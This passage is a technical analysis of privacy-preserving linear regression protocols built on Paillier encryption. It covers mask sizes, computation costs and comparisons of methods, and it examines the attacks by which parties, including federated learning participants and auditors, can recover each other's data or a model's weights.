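If the values have $k$ bits and the mask has $k + \sigma$ bits, this is less than $2^k / 2^{k+\sigma} = 2^{-\sigma}$. For values from 0 to 9 and masks from 0 to 99, it is at most 9%. Nikolaenko, Weinsberg and colleagues use the same rule to keep their masks short in *Privacy-Preserving Ridge Regression on Hundreds of Millions of Records* (2013).

The advantages from individual masks add up over a run. With ten features, four masks per feature and 200,000 steps, the parties use about eight million masks, or about $2^{23}$. Keeping the total advantage below $2^{-40}$ requires $\sigma = 63$, and $\sigma = 80$ would leave a comfortable margin.

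Bob's mask $B_1$ comes back multiplied by the Gram matrix $G$, so Alice's next mask must be wide enough to hide $GB_1$ as well as the gradient. Suppose features and weights have seven decimal digits, weights are below 100 and Gram entries are below ten million. A weight then takes 9 digits, and an 80-bit margin adds about 24, so $B_1$ has 33. An entry of $GB_1$ has up to 55 digits, so Alice's mask needs 79 with the same margin. This fits easily within the modulus, which has 925 digits at the recommended key size.

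The mask must be random in its last digits too. In the example, Bob's mask was 7 and Alice saw 8.25. If she knew that Bob used only whole-number masks, she could tell that the weight ended in .25. With $s_2 = 4$, Bob should choose among all multiples of 0.0001. He must also round his update to $s_2$ digits before adding the mask, because any further digits would reach Alice unmasked.

A narrow mask fails over many steps even if Bob draws a fresh one each time. Suppose his masks lie between 0 and 1,000, and the true weight is near 1 and hardly moves during the last 100,000 steps. If Alice averages the numbers she received and subtracts 500, her estimate will typically be within about 0.9 of the weight. The smallest number she received gives a much closer estimate, because the smallest of 100,000 such masks is usually around 0.01. With an 80-bit margin, even the smallest mask would be around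 $10^{19}$ times the size of the weight. Such leaks are serious because a party that knows several successive weights can work out the other's data.

### What a step costs

Nassar timed each operation on one 2.9 GHz Intel Xeon processor with a 1024-bit key:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Encrypt a number ($E$) | 2.1 ms |
| Decrypt a number ($D$) | 1.9 ms |
| Multiply a hidden number by a known one ($ME$) | 1.9 ms |
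| Flip the sign of a hidden number ($MI$) | 0.02 ms |
| Add two hidden numbers ($MM$) | 0.005 ms |

By his count, Alice's work in each step takes

$$n^2(ME + MM) + n(2MM + MI + E + D)$$

and Bob's takes $n(D + E + MM)$. The number of rows does not appear, since each party has already condensed its rows into totals. For ten features, Alice needs about 0.23 seconds and Bob 0.04, which makes 0.27 seconds per step and 15 hours for 200,000 steps. The setup takes less than half a second.

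The real figure is probably higher because, as the previous section noted, the count seems to leave out the $n^2$ multiplications Bob uses to form $G_2B_1$. Including them raises the total to about 26 hours. Two round trips per step, at a tenth of a second each, would add 11 hours of waiting.

The key is also too short by current standards. Nikolaenko and colleagues equate a 1024-bit Paillier key with 80-bit security, meaning that breaking it takes about $2^{80}$ operations. NCC Group recommends at least 3072 bits, three times that length. Tripling the length triples the number of multiplications in each exponentiation and makes each multiplication take about six to nine times as long, depending on the algorithm. Each operation would then take 17 to 27 times as long, so Nassar's 15 hours would become 11 to 17 days.

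Two changes would recover most of this. The first is to use shorter exponents, which the mask sizes above allow. To multiply a hidden number by $\theta_1 + B_1$, Alice raises a ciphertext to that power. A 33-digit mask gives an exponent of about 110 bits, while a mask from the whole range would give one as long as the modulus. With a 3072-bit modulus, the shorter exponent means about 28 times fewer multiplications.

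The second change is packing, which Nikolaenko and colleagues use to put about 20 numbers in one ciphertext, separated by zeros. Ten numbers of 80 digits fit into a 925-digit modulus, so Bob could encrypt each column of the Gram matrix as one ciphertext. Alice multiplies every entry in a column by the same number, so she would need one exponentiation per column instead of ten. With both changes, and counting Bob's missing multiplications, a step with a 3072-bit key would again take about a quarter of a second on Nassar's processor. 200,000 steps would still take about 14 hours, plus the waiting time.

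### Solving once instead of step by step

Once Alice has the encrypted totals $G$ and $h$, she and Bob can solve the equation $G\theta = h$ in a single exchange instead of using gradient descent. Giacomelli, Jha and colleagues (2018) present this method in *Privacy-preserving ridge regression with only linearly-homomorphic encryption*. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights, which adds a fixed number to each diagonal entry of $G$.

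1. Alice picks a random invertible matrix $R$ and a random list $r$. She computes encryptions of $GR$ and $h + Gr$, for which she only has to multiply hidden numbers by known ones, and sends them to Bob.
2. Bob decrypts both, solves the masked system and returns $\tilde\theta = (GR)^{-1}(h + Gr)$.
3. Alice computes $R\tilde\theta - r$, which equals $G^{-1}h$.

In the example, $G$ is 14 and $h$ is 25. If Alice picks $R = 3$ and $r = 2$, Bob sees 42 and 53 and returns 53/42. Alice computes 3 × 53/42 − 2 = 25/14, the exact answer.

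Bob decrypts the matrix before inverting it, so the inversion takes little computation. For ten features, Alice needs 1,100 multiplications under encryption. At Nassar's speeds, the whole exchange would take about two and a half seconds, including fresh randomness for the ciphertexts. Alice and Bob don't have to choose a learning rate or a number of steps.

The masks here can be true one-time pads because all the arithmetic is modulo $N$, without rounding, so the numbers Bob decrypts have the same distribution whatever the data. But the modulus has to be large enough for Alice to recover the weights as fractions from their remainders modulo $N$. By Giacomelli and colleagues' bound, a million rows of values between −1 and 1 with three decimal digits require a modulus of about 250 digits for ten features and about 990 digits for forty, which is slightly more than a 3072-bit key provides.

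Nikolaenko and colleagues had earlier combined additively homomorphic encryption with Yao's encrypted circuits. One server, the Evaluator, adds up the encrypted totals and masks them. A second, the Crypto Service Provider, holds the key, decrypts the masked totals and prepares a circuit that removes the masks and solves the equation. The circuit for 20 features is 270 megabytes. Nikolaenko and colleagues report that Hall and colleagues' method took two days for about 51,000 records, and estimate that their own would take about three minutes on a problem of that size.

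Gascón and colleagues also use a circuit, but solve the equation inside it by conjugate gradient descent, which picks each new direction so that it does not undo the progress made in earlier ones. With exact arithmetic, this method needs at most one step per feature. They stopped after 20 steps even with 384 features, and in 64-bit arithmetic their prediction errors stayed within about 0.2% of those from an ordinary solver. Each extra bit of precision makes the circuit larger. On a dataset with 4.2 million rows, the 32-bit version took 48 seconds and the 64-bit version took 101, but the 32-bit version's prediction error was 5.2% higher than the ordinary solver's.

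Mohassel and Zhang keep gradient descent but use no encryption in its steps. Two servers hold additive shares of the data and prepare random numbers for the multiplications in advance, so each step needs only ordinary arithmetic and an exchange of masked numbers. The step factor is a power of two, so multiplying by it only requires dropping bits. Each step uses 128 rows, and two passes through the data were enough on the datasets they tested. The network largely determines the speed. For a million rows with 784 features, the steps took 22 seconds between machines in the same region and 38 minutes between the east and west coasts of the United States, not counting the preparation.

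The most recent of these methods needs no messages during training. *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Linear Regression Training via Homomorphic Encryption* (Cho and Kim, 2025) presents PP-LR, in which a single server runs gradient descent on fully encrypted data. It uses CKKS, a fully homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic. Each multiplication adds noise to the ciphertexts, and the server has to refresh them before the noise makes them unreadable. By refreshing only when necessary and processing all features in parallel, PP-LR cut the time for five steps on 10,000 rows and 30 features from 2,231 seconds to 142. The accuracy was within 0.2% of an unencrypted run, but that run also stopped after five steps, so the comparison gives little information about how close the weights were to the exact solution.

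| Method | Data | Time | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nassar | 10 features, any number of rows | 15 hours for 200,000 steps, calculated from the timings above | The two data owners |
| Giacomelli and colleagues | 20 features, 10 million rows | Under 2 minutes | Two servers |
| Nikolaenko and colleagues | 9 features, 398 rows | 21 seconds | Two servers |
| Gascón and colleagues | 11 features, 4,898 rows | 23 seconds | Two data owners and an outside helper |
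| Mohassel and Zhang | 1,000 features, 10,000 rows | 80 seconds, nearly all of it preparation | Two servers |
| Cho and Kim | 10 features, 10,000 rows | 84 seconds for 5 steps | One server |

The times were measured on different machines, with different key sizes and accuracy targets, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap between minutes and 15 hours is too large to attribute to hardware.

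The two-server methods assume that the servers do not pool what they know. This is an extra assumption when many data owners, such as hospitals, send their data to outsiders. Bob and Alice could run the servers themselves, as Giacomelli and colleagues and Mohassel and Zhang both allow. Gascón and colleagues use an outside helper to multiply columns that belong to different owners. Without it, that stage took 110 seconds instead of one second for 50,000 rows and 20 features. Bob and Alice can skip this stage because they hold different rows. PP-LR needs no second server, but whoever holds its single key could decrypt everyone's data, so two owners who distrust each other would have to share the key in some way.

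The method of Giacomelli and colleagues is better in nearly every respect for fitting a regression to rows held by two parties. It uses the same encryption and starts from the same encrypted totals, but it produces no intermediate weights, so the parties have no long series of them to hide.

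## What each party can learn from the training protocol

Nassar starts from the simulation definition of privacy, under which a program must be able to fake everything a party sees, given only that party's input and output. But he does not write the simulators. For practical use he replaces the definition with a rule that he calls "safe exposure", under which a private item may reach the other party in only three forms:

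- encrypted with additively homomorphic encryption, under a key that belongs to the item's owner;
- added to a securely generated random number that only the owner knows;
- as an input to a protocol that someone has already proved secure, such as one based on Yao's encrypted circuits.

A protocol counts as secure if every private item obeys the rule. Nassar calls this definition equivalent to the first one, which is wrong.

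### Why hiding each item is not enough

If Bob masks his two target values, 2 and 4, with the same random number and sends them to Alice, each masked value obeys the rule because only Bob knows the mask. But Alice can subtract one from the other to learn the difference between the targets. The simulation definition rules this out because it applies to all the messages together. A simulator that does not know Bob's values can fake either message alone, but it can't give the pair the right difference.

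The rule also covers only the items on the private list, not quantities a party computes from them. If the list consists of Bob's rows, a literal reading of the rule would let him send his whole Gram matrix unencrypted.

Other protocols break the rule but satisfy the simulation definition. For example, if two parties both want to know the sum of their numbers, they can tell each other their numbers, since each could work out the other's from the sum anyway. So neither definition implies the other.

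Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, describe mistakes of this kind that they consider prevalent in work applying secure computation to data mining.

The protocol itself may still be private against semi-honest parties if the masks are fresh and wide enough, and a proof seems feasible. Bob sees ciphertexts under Alice's key and numbers that each contain one of her masks. A simulator could replace the ciphertexts with encryptions of zero and the masked numbers with random ones. It could then choose the final total of Alice's masks so that Bob arrives at the weights he is entitled to. The same approach works for Alice's side. The proof would also have to handle rounding, because the masks can affect the last digit of the weights, while the definition requires the same output every time.

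### What one set of weights reveals

Since the simulator is given the output, even a complete proof would not limit what the final weights reveal. Nassar tries to settle this by counting unknowns. After the last step, Alice knows that

$$\theta_N = \theta_{N-1} - \gamma\big((G_1 + G_2)\theta_{N-1} - (h_1 + h_2)\big).$$

She does not know the previous weights $\theta_{N-1}$, Bob's Gram matrix $G_1$ or his $h_1$. These contain $n^2 + 2n$ numbers, and she has only $n$ equations.

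The count of unknowns is too high because $G_1$ is symmetric and has only $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries. If gradient descent has converged, $\theta_{N-1}$ is also nearly equal to $\theta_N$, which Alice knows, so $n(n+3)/2$ unknowns remain. For ten features, Alice has ten equations in 65 unknowns, down from 120 in the original count.

Too few equations can still give a lot away. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

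$$G_1\theta - h_1 = h_2 - G_2\theta,$$

and Alice knows everything on the right. In the running example, her values are 9 and 15 and the exact weight is 25/14, so the right side is −15/14. Multiplying by 14 gives

$$25G_1 - 14h_1 = -15.$$

Infinitely many pairs of real numbers satisfy this equation. But if Alice knows that Bob's data are whole numbers, the only possible pairs are 5 and 10, 19 and 35, 33 and 60, and so on. If she also knows that he has two rows with features no larger than 3, his Gram value is at most 18, which leaves only the correct pair, 5 and 10.

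Larger tables are safer from this trick because Alice needs more digits of the weight to recognise the fraction. With a million rows of values up to 1, each with three decimal digits, the scaled Gram value can be as large as $10^{12}$, and she would need about 24 digits of the weight. Gradient descent with a relative error of $10^{-7}$ gives her about seven digits. The single-exchange method of Giacomelli and colleagues produces the weights as exact fractions, so Alice gets every digit.

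### Repeated runs

Each run gives Alice the value of $G_1\theta - h_1$ for one $\theta$. If she changes her data and Bob's stays the same, the next run ends at a different $\theta$ and gives her another value of the same function. The function is linear apart from the constant $h_1$, so $n+1$ runs are enough to determine it, as long as her changes move $\theta$ in $n$ independent directions.

With one feature, two runs are enough. Suppose that in the second run Alice replaces her row with one whose feature and target are both 1, so that her Gram value and her $h_2$ are both 1. The totals are now 6 and 11, and the weight is 11/6. She computes the function from her own side of the equation:

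| Run | Alice's $G_2$ and $h_2$ | Weight $\theta$ | $h_2 - G_2\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 15 | 25/14 | −15/14 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 11/6 | −5/6 |

From the first run to the second, the weight rises by 1/21 and the function rises by 5/21, so the slope, which is Bob's Gram value, is 5. Since 5 × 11/6 − $h_1$ must equal −5/6, $h_1$ is 10. Even if Alice knew the weights only to a relative error of $10^{-7}$, she would get the Gram value to within about 0.0001.

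The symmetry of $G_1$ does not reduce the number of runs she needs. After $n$ runs she knows how $G_1$ acts in $n-1$ directions, but exactly one number is still unknown, so she needs another run.

Alice does not have to cheat to do this. Two hospitals might refit a shared model every month, with new patients in Alice's table and none in Bob's. With ten features, Alice would have Bob's totals after eleven fits. Protection against malicious parties would not help either, because a trusted third person who did the regressions would give Alice the same weights. Bob would have to limit the number of runs, or the parties would have to add noise to the weights before releasing them. (A developer who lets an auditor test a private model has a similar problem, since well-chosen test data can extract the model's weights.)

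Alice can learn about Bob's data from his totals, even without seeing his rows. She can fit a regression to his data alone, which gives a weight of 10/5 = 2. If the regression includes a column of ones for a constant term, as many do, $G_1$ contains the number of Bob's rows and the sum of each column. Alice can then work out the mean and spread of every feature and the correlations between them.

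### If Alice does not follow the protocol

A malicious Alice can get Bob's totals much faster by making him decrypt his Gram matrix for her. She has held the matrix, encrypted under his key, since the setup, and at every step Bob decrypts a message that she puts together.

Alice can most easily learn a column of Bob's matrix in a run with only one step. She sends the encrypted column, with her mask added, in place of the gradient. Bob treats it as a gradient, multiplies it by $\gamma$, subtracts it from the public starting guess $\theta_0$, and returns the result with his own mask added. When he publishes his mask at the end, Alice removes both masks and recovers the column.

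In a longer run, Alice would not normally know the weights just before the last step, so she keeps them at $\theta_0$ by sending a gradient of zero plus her mask in every step except the last. Because she knows the weights are still $\theta_0$, she can also work out Bob's masks. The two-step example below shows this attack with the same masks as before.

1. Alice sends an encryption of 0 + 40. Bob decrypts 40, computes 0 − 0.05 × 40 = −2, adds his mask, 7, and sends 5. Alice adds 2 and gets 7. Since the weight is still 0, this is Bob's mask.
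2. Bob expects his mask to come back multiplied by the total Gram value, as 14 × 7 = 98, and will subtract that amount. Alice makes an encryption of 98 by multiplying the encrypted total by 7. She adds Bob's encrypted Gram value, 5, and her mask, 10. Bob decrypts 113.
3. Bob subtracts his own part, 35. Alice follows the sub-protocol honestly, so he also subtracts 67, which is 63 plus her mask of 4. He is left with 11, computes −2 − 0.05 × 11 = −2.55, adds his last mask, 3, and sends 0.45.
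4. Bob publishes the 3. Alice subtracts it, adds 0.05 × 46 = 2.3 for her own masks, and gets −0.25. Dividing by −0.05 gives 5, Bob's Gram value.

With more features, Alice gets one column of the matrix per run, or all of them in a single run if she packs the columns and $h_1$ together. For ten features and 20 digits per entry, the packed entries take up 220 digits, which fits easily within the recommended modulus.

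She can also hide what she did. Once she knows both $G_1$ and $h_1$, she can run the gradient descent by herself and find the weight that the protocol should have produced, which is 1.625 in the example. Bob holds −2.55 and is waiting for the total of her masks. If she tells him that the total is 83.5 instead of 46, he computes −2.55 + 0.05 × 83.5 = 1.625, the correct weight.

The attack violates the assumption that both parties are semi-honest. It does not break Paillier's encryption or conflict with "safe exposure", since Bob's matrix left his computer only encrypted under his own key. But Bob can't tell from a ciphertext how Alice computed it. If the parties had agreed on short masks, Bob could check the size of the numbers he decrypts. This would catch Alice if she packed several columns together, but not if she took only one. Stopping the attack completely would require Alice to prove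 that she computed each message as the protocol prescribes, which she could do with zero-knowledge proofs.

Bob can cheat too, but his cheating is easier to detect. In the sub-protocol, he is supposed to multiply Alice's Gram value by his mask, but he can multiply it by zero instead. If the Gram value is 9 and his mask is 1,000,000, the final weight will be off by 0.05 × 9 × 1,000,000 = 450,000, and he can work out the Gram value from that error. But Alice sees the weights first, so she would find −449,998 where she expected something near 2, and could refuse to tell Bob her masks.

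### When the parties see every gradient

The masks in Nassar's protocol hide the weights and gradients between steps. Many federated learning systems, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data, reveal both.

In *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2021) attacked a linear regression protocol of this kind in PySyft, an open-source framework. The two parties hold different rows. An intermediary averages their encrypted weights, and both parties decrypt the average after each step. If Alice saw the example's weights this way, one run would be enough for her to recover Bob's Gram value and $h_1$. She would see weights of 0, 1.25 and 1.625. Dividing the changes by −0.05 gives her the gradients, −25 and −7.5. Her own rows contribute −15 and −3.75, so Bob's contribute −10 and −3.75. Bob's contribution rises by 6.25 when the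 weight rises by 1.25, so his Gram value is 5, and his contribution of −10 at weight zero gives his $h_1$.

Li and colleagues also calculated what share of the victim's individual values an attacker must already know to recover the rest from the Gram matrix. The share was 13.6% for four rows of a wine dataset with eleven features, and 40% to 45% for tables with as many rows as features. For longer tables, it is at least half. By their formula, an attacker would need to know more than 99% of the values in a table with 1,000 rows and ten features. So the individual rows of a long table are fairly safe, even from someone who has its Gram matrix.

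### Parties who hold different columns

Protocols are more exposed when the parties hold different columns of one table, as a bank and an online shop might for the same customers. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. The parties have to line up their rows, so each knows which customers a message is about. The messages are closer to the raw data than a sum over a whole table is. The parties must also keep exchanging messages after training, because neither can make a prediction alone.

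Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017), in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data*, proposed an early protocol for this setting. It fits a logistic regression, a linear model that sorts items into two classes, labelled −1 and 1. The exact gradient contains an exponential function, which additively homomorphic encryption can't handle, so they approximate the contribution of each row $x$ with label $y$ by

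$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\theta^T x - \tfrac{1}{2}y\right)x.$$

One party holds the labels and some of the features, and the other holds the remaining features. Each computes its part of the expression in brackets, and they add the two parts under encryption. Each party then multiplies the encrypted sum by its own features. A third party, the coordinator, holds the private key and decrypts the gradient.

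Hardy and colleagues assume that all three parties follow the protocol and do not collude, and they do not treat the gradient as private. They state in an appendix that the protocol does not protect against leaks through the model and its successive versions. The protocol is meant to hide which customers appear in both tables. In one of their examples, a batch contains only one such customer, and the gradient reveals that customer's label.

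Hu and colleagues showed that the gradients can reveal much more. In the protocol they studied, which has no coordinator, each party learns the part of the gradient for its own features. Up to a constant factor, that part is the sum, over the rows in the batch, of the party's features in each row multiplied by that row's coefficient, $\theta^T x - 2y$. The party knows its own features, so only the coefficients are unknown. It has one equation per feature and one unknown per row, so it can almost always solve for every coefficient if the batch has no more rows than the party has features.

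Suppose the party without labels holds two features, the batch has two rows, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and training starts from zero weights. The party receives (0, 2). The second number comes only from the second row, so that row's coefficient is 2. The two coefficients sum to 0, so the first row's is −2. With zero weights the coefficient is $-2y$, so the labels are 1 and −1. The party can keep inferring labels from coefficients as long as $\theta^T x$ stays between −2 and 2, because the sign of the coefficient then depends only on the label. Hu and colleagues derive a minimum for how long this lasts, which is about 277 steps for their learning rate of 0.01 and a start from zero weights.

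The party with the labels can also attack. For each row, it learns the other party's contribution to $\theta^T x$. If the other party has only one feature, these contributions are enough to recover that feature for every row, up to a common sign. If the other party has two or more features, the contributions alone do not determine them, because infinitely many tables fit the same observations.

These passive attacks would fail on larger batches, so Hu and colleagues designed an active attack for those. The attacker invents extra features made of random numbers and multiplies the other party's encrypted values by these too, which gives it more equations. The other party would notice if asked to decrypt more ciphertexts than usual, so the attacker packs several results into each ciphertext and adds a mask. With 64-bit numbers and a 2048-bit modulus, 31 results fit in each, so the attack works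 on batches with up to 31 times as many rows as the attacker has features.

*Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack that used the spare room in Paillier's plaintexts against a protocol that trains decision trees. In that protocol, one party sends encrypted 64-bit numbers, one per row, and the other party groups the rows and returns the sum for each group. The attacker hid identifying marks in the 960 unused bits, and the marks in each sum revealed which rows the victim had grouped together. In the version with the fewest marked rows, the attacker placed all 1,860 marked rows correctly for every feature of a credit dataset.

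Hu and colleagues tested how often the sign of the coefficient gives the right label, but did not measure how well the packing works. They used images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, and 30,000 credit card records, with batches of 256 rows. On the digits, the attacker got every label right early in training, and this lasted about ten passes through the data longer when the weights started at zero than with a common random initialization. On the credit data, the same random initialization kept the success rate below 100%. Each party had 11 or 12 features in the credit data, so an attacker would have needed the packing to solve a batch of 256.

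Li and colleagues attacked linear regression in FATE, a framework from the Chinese bank WeBank, where the parties also hold different columns. The attacker solves for the victim's contributions as above, adding random features if it has too few. It then compares successive steps on the same batch to get the products of every pair of the victim's rows. After training, it requests enough predictions to work out the victim's weights, which gives one more equation per row. To recover $n$ features, the attacker must already know $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ of the victim's values, which is zero when the victim has one or two features.

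| Data | Attacker's features | Victim's features | Rows | Share already known | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor temperature | 9 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Red wine | 8 | 3 | 8 | 4.1% | 0.000004 |
| Residential buildings | 72 | 35 | 67 | 23.9% | 0.000002 |
| Residential buildings | 55 | 52 | 55 | 44.6% | 0.00008 |

The last attack took 42 minutes, and the others took less than ten. But the batches were very small, and an attacker who already knows almost half of a data table is unusual. The attack in the first row of the results table is more worrying, because the attacker started with none of the victim's data. Li and colleagues call their attacker honest but curious even when it invents features. This is a loose use of the term, since Hu and colleagues class inventing features as a deviation from the protocol. Li and colleagues propose no defence.

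The third attack requires the attacker to collude with the coordinator, who holds the private key. Weng and colleagues studied it for logistic regression in FATE, and argue that such collusion is realistic because one of the participants often runs the coordinator. The attacker stores the victim's encrypted contribution for every batch and decrypts it with the coordinator's key. When a batch is repeated, the change in the contribution equals the victim's data multiplied by the change in the victim's weights, which the coordinator knows. Once repeats have provided as many independent equations as the victim has features, the attacker can solve for the data.

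They tried this on three datasets and trained for 100 passes:

| Data | Rows | Attacker's features | Victim's features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 30,000 | 13 | 10 | All of the victim's data, for batches under 500 rows |
| Vehicle | 946 | 9 | 9 | All of the victim's data, for batches under 500 rows |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 10 | 20 | Failed |

The attack also needed a learning rate above 0.02. Weng and colleagues suspect that it failed on the breast cancer data because that table has many features and few rows.

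### Defences

Weng and colleagues suggest large batches and small learning rates, which increase bandwidth use and training time. Large batches are a weak defence if the attacker can pack ciphertexts. Weng and colleagues also consider adding noise to the data, but point out that an attacker could recover the noisy data and train an equivalent model on them.

Hu and colleagues instead add noise to the coefficients before encrypting them. They borrow the method from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result, but they do not claim its formal guarantee. On the digits, the noise reduced the attacker's success to that of random guessing, and the model still classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. The noise is added for every batch, so it also works against the packing attack.

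They also mention the simpler remedy of keeping the gradient in additive shares so that neither party sees it. Nassar's masks have much the same effect, and none of the passive attacks above works on his protocol as long as the masks are fresh and wide. The packing attack still works, because it needs only a party who will decrypt whatever the other sends.

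## Testing a private linear model on private data

Nassar's protocol is long mainly because nobody knows the weights while it runs, so most of its messages mask the weights or remove the masks' effects. In a test, the weights already exist and the developer knows them. The developer holds a list $w$ of $n$ weights, and the auditor holds a table $X$ with the features of each test item and a list $Y$ of the correct values. Paillier's scheme can multiply an encrypted number by a known one, and the developer knows one factor of every product. The repeated steps and nearly all the masks become unnecessary.

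### The squared error in one round trip

Suppose the auditor wants the model's total squared error on the test items. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\lVert Xw - Y\rVert^2 = w^TX^TXw - 2w^TX^TY + Y^TY.$$

The test data appear only in the Gram matrix $G = X^TX$, the list $h = X^TY$ and the number $Y^TY$, and the auditor can compute all three alone. The test then works as follows.

1. The auditor encrypts the entries of $G$ and $h$ under its own Paillier key and sends them to the developer.
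2. The developer raises the ciphertext of each $G_{jk}$ to the power $w_jw_k$ and the ciphertext of each $h_j$ to the power $-2w_j$. It multiplies the results together, multiplies by a fresh encryption of zero, and returns the product, which is an encryption of $w^TGw - 2w^Th$.
3. The auditor decrypts the reply and adds $Y^TY$.

The fresh encryption of zero stops the auditor, who owns the key, from checking guesses about the weights against the random part of the reply.

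For example, suppose a model has the single weight 1.8 and a test has inputs 1 and 2 with correct values 2 and 4. The auditor computes $G$ = 1 + 4 = 5 and $h$ = 2 + 8 = 10. The developer's reply contains 3.24 × 5 − 3.6 × 10 = −19.8. The auditor adds 4 + 16 = 20 and gets 0.2. This is the correct sum of squared errors, because the model predicts 1.8 and 3.6, so its squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16.

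The size of the messages does not depend on the number of test items. Because $G$ is symmetric, the auditor sends only 65 ciphertexts for ten features, and gets one back. Together they take up about 50 kilobytes at the recommended key size. At Nassar's speeds, the whole test would take about a quarter of a second with his 1024-bit key and about five to seven seconds with a 3072-bit key.

An auditor who holds all the records saves encryption time by adding up the records' Gram matrices first and encrypting only the total. *Privacy-preserving Regression on Partially Encrypted Data* (Harvan, Locher and colleagues, 2017) studies a server that trains a plaintext model on encrypted data. The data come from many separate devices, so the client encrypts a small Gram matrix for every record. This took 26 milliseconds per record with four features, or about four minutes for the 9,568 records of a power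 plant dataset.

If both parties are semi-honest, the exchange is private under the simulation definition. The developer sees only ciphertexts, and the auditor sees one number that it could compute from the error it is entitled to know. The error itself can still reveal the weight. With one feature, the auditor knows that $5w^2 - 20w + 20 = 0.2$, so the weight must be 1.8 or 2.2. With ten features, the auditor has one equation in ten unknowns, which is usually not enough to determine the weights.

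The parties could also swap roles, with the developer encrypting its weights and the auditor computing on them. *PrivDNN* (2026), a design for private tests of neural networks, compares the two arrangements and says both protect the model and the data. In the linear test, they need the same number of ciphertexts. But if the developer holds the key, it also decrypts the result, and the auditor has to trust the number it reports. It is therefore better for an audit if the auditor holds the key, although the developer then computes on numbers it can't inspect.

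### Reading the weights with an invented test

Suppose the auditor encrypts $G = 0$ and $h = 1$. No test data could produce this pair, because $G$ is zero only if every input is zero, and then $h$ is zero too. The developer follows the protocol and returns an encryption of −3.6. The auditor decrypts this, divides by −2, and gets the weight, 1.8.

With more features, the auditor can pack many weights into one reply by spacing out the entries of $h$. Suppose the weights are 1.8, 0.7 and 2.5, which the developer stores as 18, 7 and 25. The auditor sets $G$ to zero and $h$ to (1, 1,000, 1,000,000). After dividing the reply by −2, it has

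$$18 + 7{,}000 + 25{,}000{,}000 = 25{,}007{,}018,$$

and can read off all three. If each weight takes up ten digits, a modulus of 925 digits has room for about 90 of them. A model with 10,000 weights would be gone after about 110 tests.

An auditor can do this only by sending a summary that no real test would produce. *SEEK* (2022) describes a similar problem in protocols that run neural networks on private inputs. A client that deviates from such a protocol can secretly shift the values inside the network and watch how the output changes. According to *SEEK*, this attack extracts the weights more effectively than attacks on an unprotected model of the same kind.

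### Predictions for single items

An auditor who wants to know which items the model gets wrong, and not just the total error, could encrypt each item's features separately. The developer could then return an encrypted prediction for each item. Harvan and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds per prediction for the client and 0.4 milliseconds for the server, with 2048-bit keys.

An auditor who sees the model's prediction for each test item can recover the model. Each prediction is a linear combination of the $n$ weights with coefficients the auditor knows, so predictions on $n$ linearly independent items are enough to solve for all the weights. The auditor doesn't need to cheat to do this, because almost any real test with more items than features contains $n$ independent ones.

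Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this works well on commercial services. A logistic regression with $d$ features returns a probability, from which anyone can compute the weighted sum, and so recover the $d$ weights and the constant with $d + 1$ random queries. They copied two models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. When a service returns only the predicted class, their attacks needed up to a hundred times as many queries, but still produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs.

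*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, reports that such equation-solving attacks need one to four queries per weight, and that the queries don't have to be real or meaningful data. A developer might notice thousands of random inputs sent in plain text, but cannot notice them if they are encrypted.

### Proofs and noise

The developer could demand a proof that the encrypted summary comes from actual data. Zheng, Popa and colleagues (2019), in *Helen*, designed one for organisations that train a regression together and don't trust each other to follow the protocol. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any table as

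$$X = U\Sigma V^T,$$

where $\Sigma$ is diagonal and the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular and have length one. Then $X^TX = V\Sigma^2V^T$ and $X^TY = V\Sigma y^*$, where $y^*$ stands for $U^TY$. Each party proves in zero knowledge that it knows a $V$, a $\Sigma$ and a $y^*$ that fit its encrypted summary. (The summary in *Helen* contains the inverse of $X^TX$ plus a constant on the diagonal, but the same decomposition covers both.) None of the three has more than $n$ rows, so the cost of the proof does not grow with the number of records. Rounding makes $V^TV$ slightly different from the identity matrix, so the parties also prove that each entry lies within a small interval around the right value.

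The computation is heavy but feasible. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on data from four parties, each with 100,000 records and 90 features, in under three hours, including the proofs. They estimated that ordinary gradient descent would take three months under a general protocol that protects against malicious parties.

An auditor could not give such a proof for $G = 0$ and $h = 1$, because if $\Sigma$ is zero then $h$ must be zero. But it could still send a test with a single item. If the input is 1 and the correct value is 0, a squared error of 3.24 means the weight is 1.8 or −1.8. If the features of the item are 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, the error is the square of a number that contains all three weights.

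The auditor would therefore also have to prove that its numbers are in a normal range and that there are enough items. It can prove the range with more interval proofs. The number of items is easy to prove if the table has a column of ones, because one entry of $G$ is then the number of rows. But a thousand copies of the same row would pass this check, and they reveal only as much as one row. Zheng and colleagues say there is no way to ensure that a party supplies true data. Someone the developer trusts, such as the organisation that collected the records, could sign each record, and the auditor could prove that its summary comes only from signed records. That proof would have to cover every row, so the test would lose its main advantage, which is that the amount of work doesn't depend on the number of items.

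Adding noise to the reply takes much less work, since the developer only has to encrypt a random number instead of the zero. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the model's total squared error is about 100. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 would change the result by about 5%, which may be acceptable. If the summary has to stay in a normal range, the noise would also prevent the packing attack, because only the first few digits of the reply would be reliable. But an auditor who sends 1,000 copies of the item with input 1 and value 0 gets 3,240, give or take 5, and can work out that the weight is 1.8 to within about 0.001. If nothing limits the range, the auditor can multiply the whole summary by a number large enough that the noise no longer matters.

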